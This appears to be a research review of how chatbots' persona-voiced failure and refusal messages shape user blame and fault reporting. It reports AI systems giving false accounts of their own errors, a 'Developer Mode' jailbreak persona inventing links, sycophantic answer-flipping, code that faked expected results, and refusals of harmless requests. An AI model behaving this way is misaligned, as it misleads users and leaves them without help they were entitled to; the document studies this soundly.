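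In research on aggression towards chatbots that made errors, perceived humanness increased users' frustration directly, but it also increased their satisfaction with the service, which reduced frustration. Frustrated users were also less likely to use highly offensive words against a more human-like chatbot. A company that measured frustration by counting insults might therefore wrongly conclude that a persona had calmed its users.

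Human-likeness may also make people think about fairness. *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) reports a field experiment with an American clothing retailer whose chatbot bought used clothes from customers. The chatbot was randomly given up to three human-like features: humour, short delays and social presence. These features led more customers to complete a sale, but with all three, customers also became more sensitive to the size of the offer. Schanke and colleagues suggest that customers had started to judge the offer or negotiate as they would with a person. These chats involved no failures, but users who think this way might resent an assistant that says it would rather not help.

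### Why the results differ

The severity of the failure may explain the difference. Brendel and colleagues studied minor errors. If an AI agent deleted a user's database, as Replit's agent did, the thought that everyone makes mistakes would be little comfort. But severity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the harm Crolic and colleagues found depended on how customers felt before the chatbot did anything.

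Whether users are already angry when they arrive explains more of the difference between the two sets of findings. Participants in an experiment on a chatbot's small errors have little reason to be angry beforehand, so they may resemble the calm customers whom human-likeness did not put off. If so, the findings describe different users and don't conflict. However, a calm user can become an angry one within an afternoon. Someone may forgive the message "I'm worn out today" the first time they read it, but by the fifth attempt they are already angry before they see it.

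Whether the user eventually gets help may matter even more. In *Users taking the blame?*, Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine consulting a humanoid robot at a doctor's practice. The robot had either a face and a warm greeting or a plain display and a greeting meant to convey competence. It gave a diagnosis, said it could not give one, or transferred the patient to a human doctor who gave the diagnosis. A second experiment replaced the diagnosis with a treatment recommendation at a dermatologist's.

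When nobody solved the problem, the robot's design did not clearly affect how much responsibility people took for the outcome. When a doctor stepped in, people took more responsibility if the robot was warm. This difference was borderline among the 325 participants in the first experiment (3.42 against 2.87 on a seven-point scale) but clearer among the 249 in the second (3.10 against 2.49).

Human-likeness seems to help least while a problem is still unsolved, which is when an outage message appears. No known experiment has varied the severity of the failure, the user's anger and whether the problem was resolved together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

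### When the company keeps the blame

In their second experiment, Meyer and colleagues asked separately how responsible the user, the robot and the dermatologist's practice were for the outcome. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | User | Robot | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 3.65 | 4.63 | 4.61 |
| The robot fails and nobody helps | 2.07 | 5.03 | 5.66 |
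| The robot fails and a doctor helps | 2.79 | 4.36 | 5.04 |

People held the practice about a point more responsible for an unsolved failure than for a success. The robot's responsibility rating rose by only 0.4, which could be due to chance. Participants seem to have blamed the business that deployed the robot rather than the robot itself, even though the robot announced the failure.

After a doctor had helped, people held the warm robot less responsible than the competent one (4.00 against 4.73), but they held the practice about equally responsible (5.06 and 5.03). Meyer and colleagues infer that warmth reduces blame for the robot but not for the firm. The evidence is weak, because the difference for the robot was borderline and the margin of error for the practice doesn't rule out a drop of nearly 0.7 points.

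A character could still shift blame if it made the assistant seem more like an employee. Meyer and colleagues cite Leo and Huh, who found that people blamed the firm more and the robot less when a robot failed, but did the opposite when a human employee failed. A face and a warm greeting were apparently not enough to shift blame to the robot. The robot also said only that it could not give a diagnosis, whereas "I'm worn out today" would have attributed the failure to something within the robot itself.

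Users may not see a human weakness as the character's own. In an online experiment with 228 participants, a customer service chatbot made human-like typing errors. The errors did not make it seem more human, and in their comments participants attributed them to the developer. In other experiments, customer service agents who made a typo and then corrected it seemed more human and more helpful than agents who made none. The correction may explain the difference, and a line about the character's mood during an outage does not include one.

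### An AI that takes the blame for a person

The researcher Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Hohenstein and Jung (2019), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that people sometimes do the reverse and blame an AI in place of a person.

In one experiment, students used a messaging app to try to agree with a stranger on who should get a place in a lifeboat. Some used WhatsApp, while others used Google's Allo, which suggested replies that they could send with a tap. The stranger worked for the researchers and either cooperated or refused to agree. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage. The main analysis covered 98 conversations.

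When the conversation failed, the stranger's average share of the blame was 83.5 per cent on WhatsApp but 64 per cent on Allo. The students' own share was similar on both (16.5 and 20.1 per cent), and the remaining 16 per cent or so on Allo went to the AI. A few students probably account for much of the AI's share, because its average falls to 7.5 per cent without the most extreme answers. When the conversation succeeded, the AI received almost no credit.

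The stranger never used a suggested reply, so the AI did not contribute to the refusal to agree. The students couldn't see this and gave the AI some of the blame. They also trusted the uncooperative stranger more on Allo than on WhatsApp.

The size of the shift is uncertain because only the Allo group had the AI as a third option, and people dividing blame among three options may give some to each regardless of what they are. The AI's low share of credit for successful conversations is some evidence against this explanation, though people may be more willing to spread blame than credit. Google was not an option, so some students who chose "AI" may have meant the company that built it. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can draw blame away from a person, but it didn't test whether a character would draw blame away from its operator.

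### Blame that falls on the user

Emotional language can accompany a shift of blame towards the user. *Who Is Responsible for a Dialogue Breakdown?* (Uchida, Minato and colleagues, 2019) had 28 Japanese people talk for about ten minutes with ERICA, a very human-like android that often failed to hear or understand them. With half the participants, ERICA only asked again, for instance "What did you say?" With the other half, it sometimes apologised and sometimes told them to speak more clearly. From the seventh failure it also sounded annoyed, at first with itself and eventually with the user.

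Participants then moved a slider to divide the cause of the errors between ERICA and themselves. The second group attributed significantly more of the cause to themselves. They also rated ERICA as more irritated (4.86 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale), but they liked it about as much as the first group and were more willing to talk to it another day.

This experiment comes closer than the others on blame to testing wording that expresses a mood, but the mood may have had little effect. ERICA had to ask again only 6.6 times on average in the second group, so many participants probably never heard the annoyed lines. They were more likely to have heard a request to speak more clearly, which implies that the user is at fault whether or not the speaker has feelings.

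Uchida and colleagues wanted users to feel guilty so that they would cooperate, but they acknowledge that conversations usually break down because of the robot's limited understanding of language. Participants therefore accepted more blame for failures that were mostly not their fault, and the number of failures did not clearly fall. A message such as "I'm worn out, there are so many people here today" could have a similar effect if users felt that they were asking too much. They might then use the assistant less, when the company ought to add servers.

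How people perceive a machine's mind also seems to affect how much they blame themselves. Earlier research linked agency (planning and acting) to greater responsibility when the agent had clearly caused harm. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied a case where the cause was less clear. Forty-eight young Japanese adults played a ten-round game for money against a person, a small robot and a computer. In each round, each player chose to ask for more or give way, and both lost money if both asked for more.

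The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. The partner's choices came in a random order that made that sum almost impossible to reach. Someone who asked for more every time, for example, would have finished with 340 yen. Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the disappointing result.

People who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43). Those who saw more experience (feeling) in it held it more responsible (0.34). Kawai and colleagues suggest that when the cause is unclear, people find it hard to believe that an intelligent robot is at fault. By this reasoning, users might blame the character a little if it claims to be tired, but would blame themselves if it seems competent.

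Kawai and colleagues did not vary how much the robot appeared to feel, so people who were already annoyed with it may have credited it with more feelings. The researchers report no such relationship for the computer, but its correlation for experience was 0.28, only slightly below the robot's and just short of statistical significance. A robot's body may therefore matter less than they suggest, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to chat assistants. The researchers had caused the shortfall, but the questionnaire let participants blame only themselves or their partner.

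### The character's rank and gender

Users may blame a character less if they expect less of it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft to safety with advice from six artificial teammates. Each teammate looked like either a soldier or a machine and had a rank of one, two or three stars, while participants had two. All the teammates gave wrong advice equally often.

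On hard missions, people blamed the one-star human-like teammate 0.73 points less on a seven-point scale than the one-star machine. They tended to blame human-like teammates with two or three stars more than the equivalent machines, so looking human did not in itself reduce blame. One participant excused a junior teammate as "least experienced", while another said they had "Expected more from 3-star agents". These comments fit Crolic and colleagues' explanation that raised expectations lead to disappointment. Users may also blame a character less if it admits to being worn out, because it seems less capable, but they might then expect less of its answers too.

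The findings on rank are tentative because participants did not see teammates with more stars as more like leaders. Gall and Stanton also conclude that people took more of the blame when their teammate was human-like and low in rank, but they measured only how much people blamed the teammate. A participant who blamed the teammate less might have blamed the difficult mission or nobody at all.

The character's gender could matter too. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes research in which adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more. It also notes that journalists have called Amazon's Alexa "manic" and "hysterical" when explaining its glitches. People can evidently attribute a mood to a faulty assistant even when no message suggests one, and the mood they choose may reflect a stereotype about women. The same line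 about being tired might therefore earn sympathy for one persona and criticism for another.

### Does a mood move blame from the operator to the character?

Only one of the studies that asked people to assign responsibility included the company.

| Study | Who could receive blame | Company's share measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, second experiment | User, robot, dermatologist's practice | Yes |
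| Hohenstein and Jung | User, conversation partner, AI | No |
| Uchida and colleagues | User, android | No |
| Kawai and colleagues | User, game partner | No |
| Gall and Stanton | Artificial teammate | No |

Crolic and colleagues measured customers' opinions of the company rather than how much they blamed it. The two can differ, since customers may think less of a company merely because the chat was unpleasant. Brendel and colleagues studied whether users look for a cause, which doesn't show whom they blame when they find one.

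There is therefore no good evidence that describing a failure as a mood shifts blame from the operator to the character. The one study that measured the company's share of the blame suggests that people hold the company responsible even when a friendly robot delivers the bad news. But its participants imagined standing in a doctor's practice, surrounded by the business. Someone who reads "I'm worn out today" in a chat window sees only the character and may not think of the company as readily.

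A mood wording could more plausibly help the company by making users less curious about the cause or more inclined to think they asked too much. Either effect would reduce complaints to the company, even though no one blamed the character. Blame ratings alone would be a poor way to detect this, so researchers would also need to ask an open question about what happened, before mentioning any possible culprit, and record how many people name the company.

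A company can acknowledge its role in a failure without sounding cold. For example, "Sorry, we don't have enough servers for everyone right now" gives the technical cause and makes clear that the company could fix it. It also avoids a problem in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, where people disliked an assistant that blamed its engineers as if it had no connection to them. No known experiment has compared this use of "we" with a character's "I" during an outage.

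## Experiments on whether people report a machine's faults

Users who blame a company for a fault don't necessarily report it. They first have to notice that something went wrong, see it as a fault rather than a passing state, think that a report would be useful, and be willing to criticise. A failure message worded as a mood could stop them at any of the last three steps.

### Between the fault and the report

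Adding a line about the assistant's mood to a failure message probably makes little difference to whether people notice the failure, because they would learn of it from any failure message. If the assistant gives a wrong answer without a failure message, users have to spot the mistake themselves.

The wording is more likely to affect whether users see a fault. Attribution theory predicts that a user who reads "I'm worn out today" may wait instead of reporting a fault, and human-likeness seems to make people search less for a cause anyway. Expectations also affect what users see as a fault, and people who expect one have less reason to report it. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* gives the example of a recommendation system that is useful 60 per cent of the time, which could seem a success or a failure depending on the user and the purpose. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026),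 a study of tutors that students perceived as human or AI, one participant called an AI tutor's mistake "expected" because AI "doesn't remember a lot".

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 eBay users for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, and some doubted that product teams would read their feedback or fix the problem. A mood line doesn't identify a fault to repair, so it gives these users even less reason to think a report would help.

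Finally, users may keep quiet to spare the character's feelings. Most of the relevant experiments concern this step, but they usually measure how favourably people rate a machine rather than whether they report a fault.

### Politeness to a computer that asks about itself

In 1999, Nass, Moon and Carney published two experiments on whether people are more positive about a computer when they give their opinion to that computer than when they give their opinion elsewhere.

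In the text-based experiment, a computer presented each of 30 Stanford students with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then gave them a 12-question test, told them all that they had answered eight correctly, and praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "helpful" and "warm". Ten rated it on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

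Students who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than either of the other groups. The second experiment, with a computer that spoke, produced the same pattern. In a 1994 account of this research, the average overall score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Answers on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

The text-based computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and never mentioned emotions. If students were polite even to this machine, users might be even more careful with an assistant that says it is worn out.

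However, each group had only ten people. With groups that small, two averages must differ by about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. Nass and colleagues found differences of 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations, but the margins of error were wide, and the true effect could be much smaller.

### Attempts to find the effect again

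Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original script, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The average score was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one, and the answers varied about equally. The margin of error rules out a politeness effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation, but not a smaller one.

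Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to machines only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, few people had used a computer that behaved socially. Heyselaar's suggestion contradicts the original social-actors theory, in which experience should make no difference. If Heyselaar is right, users may have been more polite to the first chatbots than they will be to later ones.

Another explanation is that participants were polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected through the cloud. The scores fit this, since both of Heyselaar's groups rated the computer about as highly as the original polite group had. But the comparison is weak evidence because the students came from different countries and were tested three decades apart. Heyselaar left out the original study's questionnaire on paper, which could have helped to test the idea because people don't expect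 a sheet of paper to pass their answers to a computer.

*The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002) found that people were less polite about a device when it was present, expressing fewer likes and more dislikes. The 25 participants, none of whom had used a handheld computer before, each carried out seven tasks on one of four handheld computers or a smartphone. Seeing the device may have reminded them of what had annoyed them. But their earlier performance with the device seemed to explain their attitudes much better than its presence did, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest that politeness may depend on how well things have gone. If so, users may be least polite after a failure, though 25 people spread over five devices are too few to settle this.

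Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested whether people are polite to robots. In the experiment, 107 students at a German military university chatted for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper, a different robot or a tablet then asked them to rate Pepper and the conversation. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Who asked | How likeable Pepper was | Quality of the conversation |
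|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.05 | 4.16 |
| A different robot | 2.78 | 4.13 |
| A tablet | 3.09 | 4.36 |

None of the differences between Pepper and the other two was statistically significant, and the tablet received slightly better ratings than Pepper. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the experiment as a failed replication of the 1999 work.

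Leichtmann and Nitsch warn against concluding that the effect doesn't exist. They calculate that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Pepper also stood still during the ratings and called itself "robot 1", which may have made it seem less like a person. Most importantly for fault reports, participants had little criticism to hold back because the conversation was pleasant. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and joked about painting the laboratory walls glitter-pink. They suggest that participants might have been more polite in their ratings if Pepper had made a few small errors.

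Other replications give mixed results. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people rated a virtual character as more competent when it asked for the ratings itself than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room, but ratings on three other scales didn't differ. Carolus and colleagues found no difference between answers given on the phone people had just used and answers given on another phone. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added human-like features, such as pictures or voices, to automated interviews in three studies with more than 1,000 participants each, and found only one very small effect.

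Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to appease or engage an interviewer labelled as human than one labelled as a computer. Overall, the evidence doesn't support the idea that people have a large, automatic tendency to be polite to every machine. There may still be a small effect that depends on the situation, and it might appear when an assistant has just expressed distress.

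### A robot with a sad face

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that expressed regret about a mistake. They analysed the reactions of 21 people who made a pretend omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. Version A worked silently and made no mistakes. Version B was also silent but dropped a polystyrene egg. Version C dropped an egg too, but looked exaggeratedly sad, said "I'm sorry" and said it would try something different. At the end, it asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job.

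At least nine participants seemed not to know how to answer. One wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. Another thought "no" was the right answer but "felt really bad saying it", and thought the robot looked sad when turned down, although its face hadn't changed.

Hamacher and colleagues conclude that people may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings. But they describe only one person whose answer clearly differed from her later choice. She first said "maybe", but the robot understood only "yes" and "no". She then said "yes", and afterwards chose version A on the questionnaire. Five participants said that being unable to qualify a negative answer made them more uncomfortable, so the yes-or-no format may explain some of the apparent dishonesty. Most participants had no need to lie, since 15 of the 21 chose version C for the job.

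Only version C asked people whether it had got the job, so the experiment can't show whether its sad face caused the discomfort. People might feel awkward refusing a job to any robot that asked for one. Version C also asked for an overall judgment, not a fault report, and everyone had already seen the egg fall. The experiment is only an analogy for a persona-voiced message in a chat window, but it shows how a display of emotion and a request for feedback can work badly together.

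People sometimes report a machine's errors even when doing so makes them uncomfortable. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, 28 people assembled a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm that made mistakes. A few felt uncomfortable about reporting the mistakes, and one hadn't planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it. But when the robot relied entirely on people's reports, participants reported every error in the assembly task and 91.7 per cent of those in the packing task.

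Those figures count only errors that participants later said they had noticed, so they don't show how often people miss an error altogether. The participants also knew how to speak to the robot and needed it to do the task properly. Someone who closes a chat window after reading "I'm worn out today" doesn't have the same opportunity or incentive to report the fault.

### What recent studies of assistants measure

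No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 varies an assistant's persona and counts complaints, thumbs-down ratings or bug reports. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes fairly close, studying how users evaluate an assistant given different personas. Its instructions for a flattering persona are to be warm and to avoid "I don't know" if saying so would make the user less confident. But it studies approval of the assistant rather than reporting of its faults, and a flattering persona is not the same as one with a mood.

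Users' tone in everyday conversations gives some reason to doubt that they worry much about an assistant's feelings. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt (terse requests without softening language) in 81.5 per cent of cases, polite in 5.6 per cent and deferential in 0.4 per cent. These figures are only indirect evidence, because a person who types "fix this table" may still hesitate to tell a sad character that it has failed.

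A persona might keep people polite to an AI for longer. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster during conversations with an AI than with a human, but more slowly if the AI had a human-like avatar. The experiment did not measure whether people hid the AI's faults.

Some people say they are more honest with a machine. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), participants said they had answered a virtual meeting host's questions honestly, and one expected to be more honest with it "because it's an inanimate being". But the host asked about problems in the meeting. If people are polite to machines, it is easier to tell a machine that a colleague talks too much than to tell it that its own work is bad. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, participants told the researchers about mistakes by human and AI tutors equally often, with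 five instances of each. Ten instances are too few to prove much, and comments made to researchers can't show what participants would have said to the tutor.

A direct test could give users an assistant that stops halfway through a spreadsheet because of a software fault. Half would read a message about the assistant's mood and half a technical message. Within each group, the assistant would ask half the users what went wrong, and the other half would receive a plain form from the company. If the mood message reduced reports only when the assistant asked, politeness would be the likely reason. If it reduced reports equally on the form, users had probably already decided that there was no fault or that reporting it was pointless.

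### Reporting outside the character

If users are polite to an assistant when they report its faults to it, a company should collect fault reports through a channel separate from the character. Leichtmann and Nitsch recommend using a separate device to evaluate a robot if accuracy is important, even though their own experiment found no politeness effect. For an assistant, the equivalent is a form in the company's voice, which costs little and does no harm if users turn out not to be polite to software.

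Frik and colleagues similarly advise companies to keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons but add a separate "Report a problem" option, though for a different reason. They asked interviewees to imagine a problem with an AI feature on eBay and show how they would report it. When the problem seemed technical or serious, some passed over the icons, especially if they thought the icons were only for voting. Interviewees also preferred short labels such as "Technical problem" to chattier ones such as "There was a technical problem", so a report form doesn't need the character's voice.

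Some interviewees wanted to tell the chatbot about problems directly, because they expected a conversation to let them explain in more depth. Moving all reports out of the chat would remove that option. An assistant could help these users describe what happened and then open the company's form, where they could add criticism before sending it. The form should also make clear who reads it. If Heyselaar's cloud explanation is right, people may stay polite even on a separate form because they think the character will see it.

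A separate reporting form can't recover reports that users gave up on earlier. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 users who encounter the same fault. The mood message halves the share who recognise the fault and also makes some users reluctant to criticise the character. The separate form removes only that reluctance.

| Users who... | Technical message | Mood message, character asks | Mood message, separate form |
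|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| See it as a fault | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Also think a report is useful | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Send a report | 90 | 30 | 45 |

The form recovers 15 of the 60 lost reports. To recover the rest, the company would have to change the failure message itself, so that users know something is broken and that reporting it could help.

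## Observations of assistants in use: logs, interviews and incidents

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the wording of the failure message and participants had little at stake. In records of everyday use, users ask for things they actually want, but researchers don't control the assistant's replies, so two replies that differ in wording usually differ in subject too.

### Votes on refusals

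In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read answers from two AI models, and vote for one or declare a tie. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated ethical refusals, given because a request seems unsafe, illegal or improper, from technical refusals, given because the model lacks an ability or information.

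| Answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones, and less than a third as often when the other model gave a normal answer. The gap remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the answers were, and how closely they matched the request. With these controls, an ethical refusal was 37 percentage points less likely to win than a normal answer, and a technical refusal was 21 points less likely.

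The two kinds of refusal respond to different requests, so the votes don't by themselves show that users prefer "I can't" to "I shouldn't". In Pasch's examples, the ethical refusal goes to someone who asks how to hack a computer, and the technical one to someone who asks for the current price of gold. If neither model has live prices, the rival's answer about gold is not much better than a refusal, whereas a rival that explains how to hack a computer gives the user a real answer to vote for. Pasch adjusts for the models and their answers but not for the subject of the request.

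The labels don't reliably describe how a refusal is worded. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which doesn't mention ethics and was labeled ethical because of what the user asked. Some users who voted against ethical refusals may therefore have been objecting to the lack of a reason, which people also disliked in the controlled studies of refusals.

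The effect of length fits this explanation. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, a large difference given that ethical refusals win only 8 per cent of the time. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals. "I don't have access to real-time data" gives the reason in one sentence, whereas an ethical refusal may need more words to give a reason or suggest an alternative. This is a guess, because Pasch did not record which refusals did either.

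Users judged ethical refusals a little less harshly when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request as sensitive: 11 per cent of these refusals won, against 7 per cent when the request was not flagged. The tool did not flag 70 per cent of the requests that were refused on ethical grounds, which included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Many of the votes against refusals may reflect annoyance that the assistant refused something harmless, which better wording could reduce but not remove.

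### Asking a chatbot why it was wrong

In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, for evidence of what users think caused a failure. Erdal found 24 conversations in which a user noticed an error and pursued it over several messages, and analysed six of them closely.

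The title comes from a user who wanted the web page with drivers for a laptop. ChatGPT supplied three links, none of which worked. When the user complained, it apologised and suggested that the link "may have changed since I last checked". This technical failure message was false, because the model had never checked any link. In Weiner's terms, the message puts the cause outside the system and makes it seem temporary, so a user who believes it might reasonably ask for a newer link. A fourth attempt would probably have failed too, because the model was composing plausible web addresses without looking them up.

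In another conversation, the assistant's persona changed what an error seemed to mean. The user had begun with a long prompt telling ChatGPT to play "Developer Mode", an edgy persona that claims it can do anything and makes up answers when it doesn't know them. The persona then gave the user several dead links for downloading software. When the user asked whether it had made up the websites, it replied "You got me there!" and admitted that they were fake. The user wrote "Dick move dude" and left.

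Before the confession, the dead links could have been an honest mistake. Afterwards they looked like deliberate deceit, and the user responded with moral criticism, as attribution theory predicts when people think the cause of a fault was controllable. But the confession was as unreliable as the links, so it is not good evidence of a motive. This is also an extreme case, because the user had asked for a character that invents things. Still, it shows that a persona can make a fault seem worse as well as more endearing.

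Erdal's explanation is that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer. When a user demands an explanation, the model writes something that has the form of one, which Erdal calls *performative accountability*. An experiment by Pütz and Esposito, which Erdal describes, shows the same problem. A chatbot apologised each time they questioned its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They first asked it whether 9791 is a prime number, and it said no. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised for having misspoken and said yes, which is correct. When they asked again if it was sure, it apologised again and went back to no.

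Some users suspect that chatbots invent facts but still ask them to explain their errors. One caught ChatGPT giving the wrong number for an asteroid and asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied it and blamed an error in the information. When the user challenged it again, it wrote that it could not hallucinate because it lacked human sensations, and later that it might have confused two asteroids. The user eventually gave up on the explanation and, knowing that these systems invent facts, included the correct number when asking about the asteroid again.

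Other users never asked why the assistant had failed. One user who wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case corrected ChatGPT twice, then pasted in 175 words of accurate background, and thanked it once the result was satisfactory.

These conversations can't show how common any of these reactions is. Erdal found them by searching for users' words such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies from the chatbot, so users who believed a false explanation or left without comment are mostly missing. The user with the laptop changed the subject after the excuse about the link, and nobody knows whether they believed it. The models are also old, and current assistants can look up links. But they may still be guessing when they explain their own failures, and a confident technical guess could mislead users more than a claim about the assistant's mood, because users have more reason to take the technical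 guess literally.

### What users type after an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied far more conversations in much less detail. They collected 489,283 answers and the users' replies from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly. A language model classified the replies as *checking* (asking for evidence or confirmation), *challenging* (disputing or correcting the answer) or *accepting* (carrying on without doing either). Of the 368,644 replies to answers that contained something to check, 28.7 per cent were checks or challenges.

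The table shows how much more or less often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when the assistant expressed uncertainty or refused part of a request. A value of 2 means the ratio of checks (or challenges) to acceptances was twice that for other answers.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, all tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Uncertainty, technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 |
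| Refusal, all tasks | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Refusal, seeking information | 1.83 | 2.93 |

In technical help, users who read an uncertain answer asked more questions and disputed it less. This is roughly what a designer would want, and it agrees with the laboratory finding that "I'm not sure" prompts people to check. But the differences are small, and hard problems probably lead to both more uncertain answers and more questions, so the uncertain wording itself may have had little effect.

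Users seeking information often argued with refusals. Attribution theory predicts this when a refusal seems to express a wish that persuasion might change, but users would also argue with a refusal that was mistaken. Biswas and Lin did not separate refusals by the reason given, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation applies. They also had no category for moods.

These data largely exclude the people who matter most for failure messages. An exchange counted only if the user wrote back, which leaves out anyone who read a refusal and closed the window. Users who looked up the answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation were counted as accepting the assistant's response. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 89 per cent of the checks and 92 per cent of the challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

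Biswas and Lin also examined whether doubt carries over from one answer to the next. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap reflects differences between conversations. In a tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers, whereas in others they questioned hardly any. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates of the gap ranged from slightly below zero to about 8 points, depending on the method.

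Ordinary logs may not show whether a persona-voiced message changed users' behavior, because the messages weren't assigned at random. If users checked more answers after reading "I'm worn out today", the message might have made them cautious, or it might have appeared mainly in conversations with people who were already cautious. A company could tell these apart by assigning the message at random.

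### Users who see both a tool and a person

Interviews can reveal how people reconcile a friendly voice with repeated errors, while logs record only what they type. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* reports 2025 interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. Twenty-eight described the model as a tool and 25 as something like a person. Twenty switched between these views, sometimes within a few sentences.

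One student considered the model "just a mathematical framework" that could not be trusted, but also called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about being rude when it kept misunderstanding a request for a recipe. Another told the model to stop repeating a coding error, then immediately added that the model wasn't human and had no consciousness. Both students seemed to keep their mechanical understanding of the system while speaking to it socially, which counts against the simple worry that a persona replaces an accurate mental model with a false one.

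The researchers think that seeing the assistant as a tool keeps users' expectations realistic, while seeing it as a person makes correcting it more bearable. They also suggest that a user who treats a failure as a human slip may forgive it and keep relying on the system when it would be wiser to stop.

The interviews give only limited evidence of that danger. Thirty-one students said they verified output by other means, and 22 had stopped using the model for particular tasks after it failed. One found that a graph never changed because the model had written a function that produced the expected results whatever the data, and afterwards checked documentation first. Even if these students forgave the model, many acted on what they had learned. But their habits were self-reported, and someone asking for a film recommendation has less reason to be careful than a student entering a profession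 where errors have consequences. Their assistants also hadn't claimed to be tired or reluctant, so the students had attributed human qualities to them on their own.

A failure message could make it easier for users to switch between seeing the assistant as a character and seeing it as a tool. "Sorry about this, the file was too large for me to open" keeps a friendly voice and includes a cause the user can act on when they think of the system as a tool. "I'm not in the mood for big files" fits only the view of the assistant as a character.

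### Refusals during mental health support

A refusal can hurt more when the user has been confiding in the assistant. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Survey participants rated the effects of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to neutral, but interviewees expressed stronger feelings.

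One user felt "kind of betrayed" by a refusal even though "it was just the machine with safety protocols". Another was angry because he thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and a friend was "supposed to talk to me about everything". He later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Both reactions fit the theory that people treat computers as social actors.

A third user described a message from Replika, an AI companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." She found it more positive than ordinary refusals, which had made her feel ashamed. This is one of the few examples from a real product that resembles a persona-voiced failure message. It presents the failure as the companion's shortcoming rather than the user's, and implies that the companion will improve. If the app's operator has ruled out the topic, that implication is misleading, and the user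 may keep bringing the topic up.

The same user disliked refusals that steer the conversation elsewhere without saying so. She said they could feel gentler to newcomers, but over time she learned to recognise the stock phrases and found them "camouflaged". She preferred a blunt refusal because she knew what had happened. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues liked vague partial answers best of the refusals they saw, but they read eight unrelated replies, while this user could compare months of conversations with a companion. One person's view doesn't outweigh an experiment with 480 people, but it suggests that an evasive style may lose its appeal with use, which a single session would not reveal.

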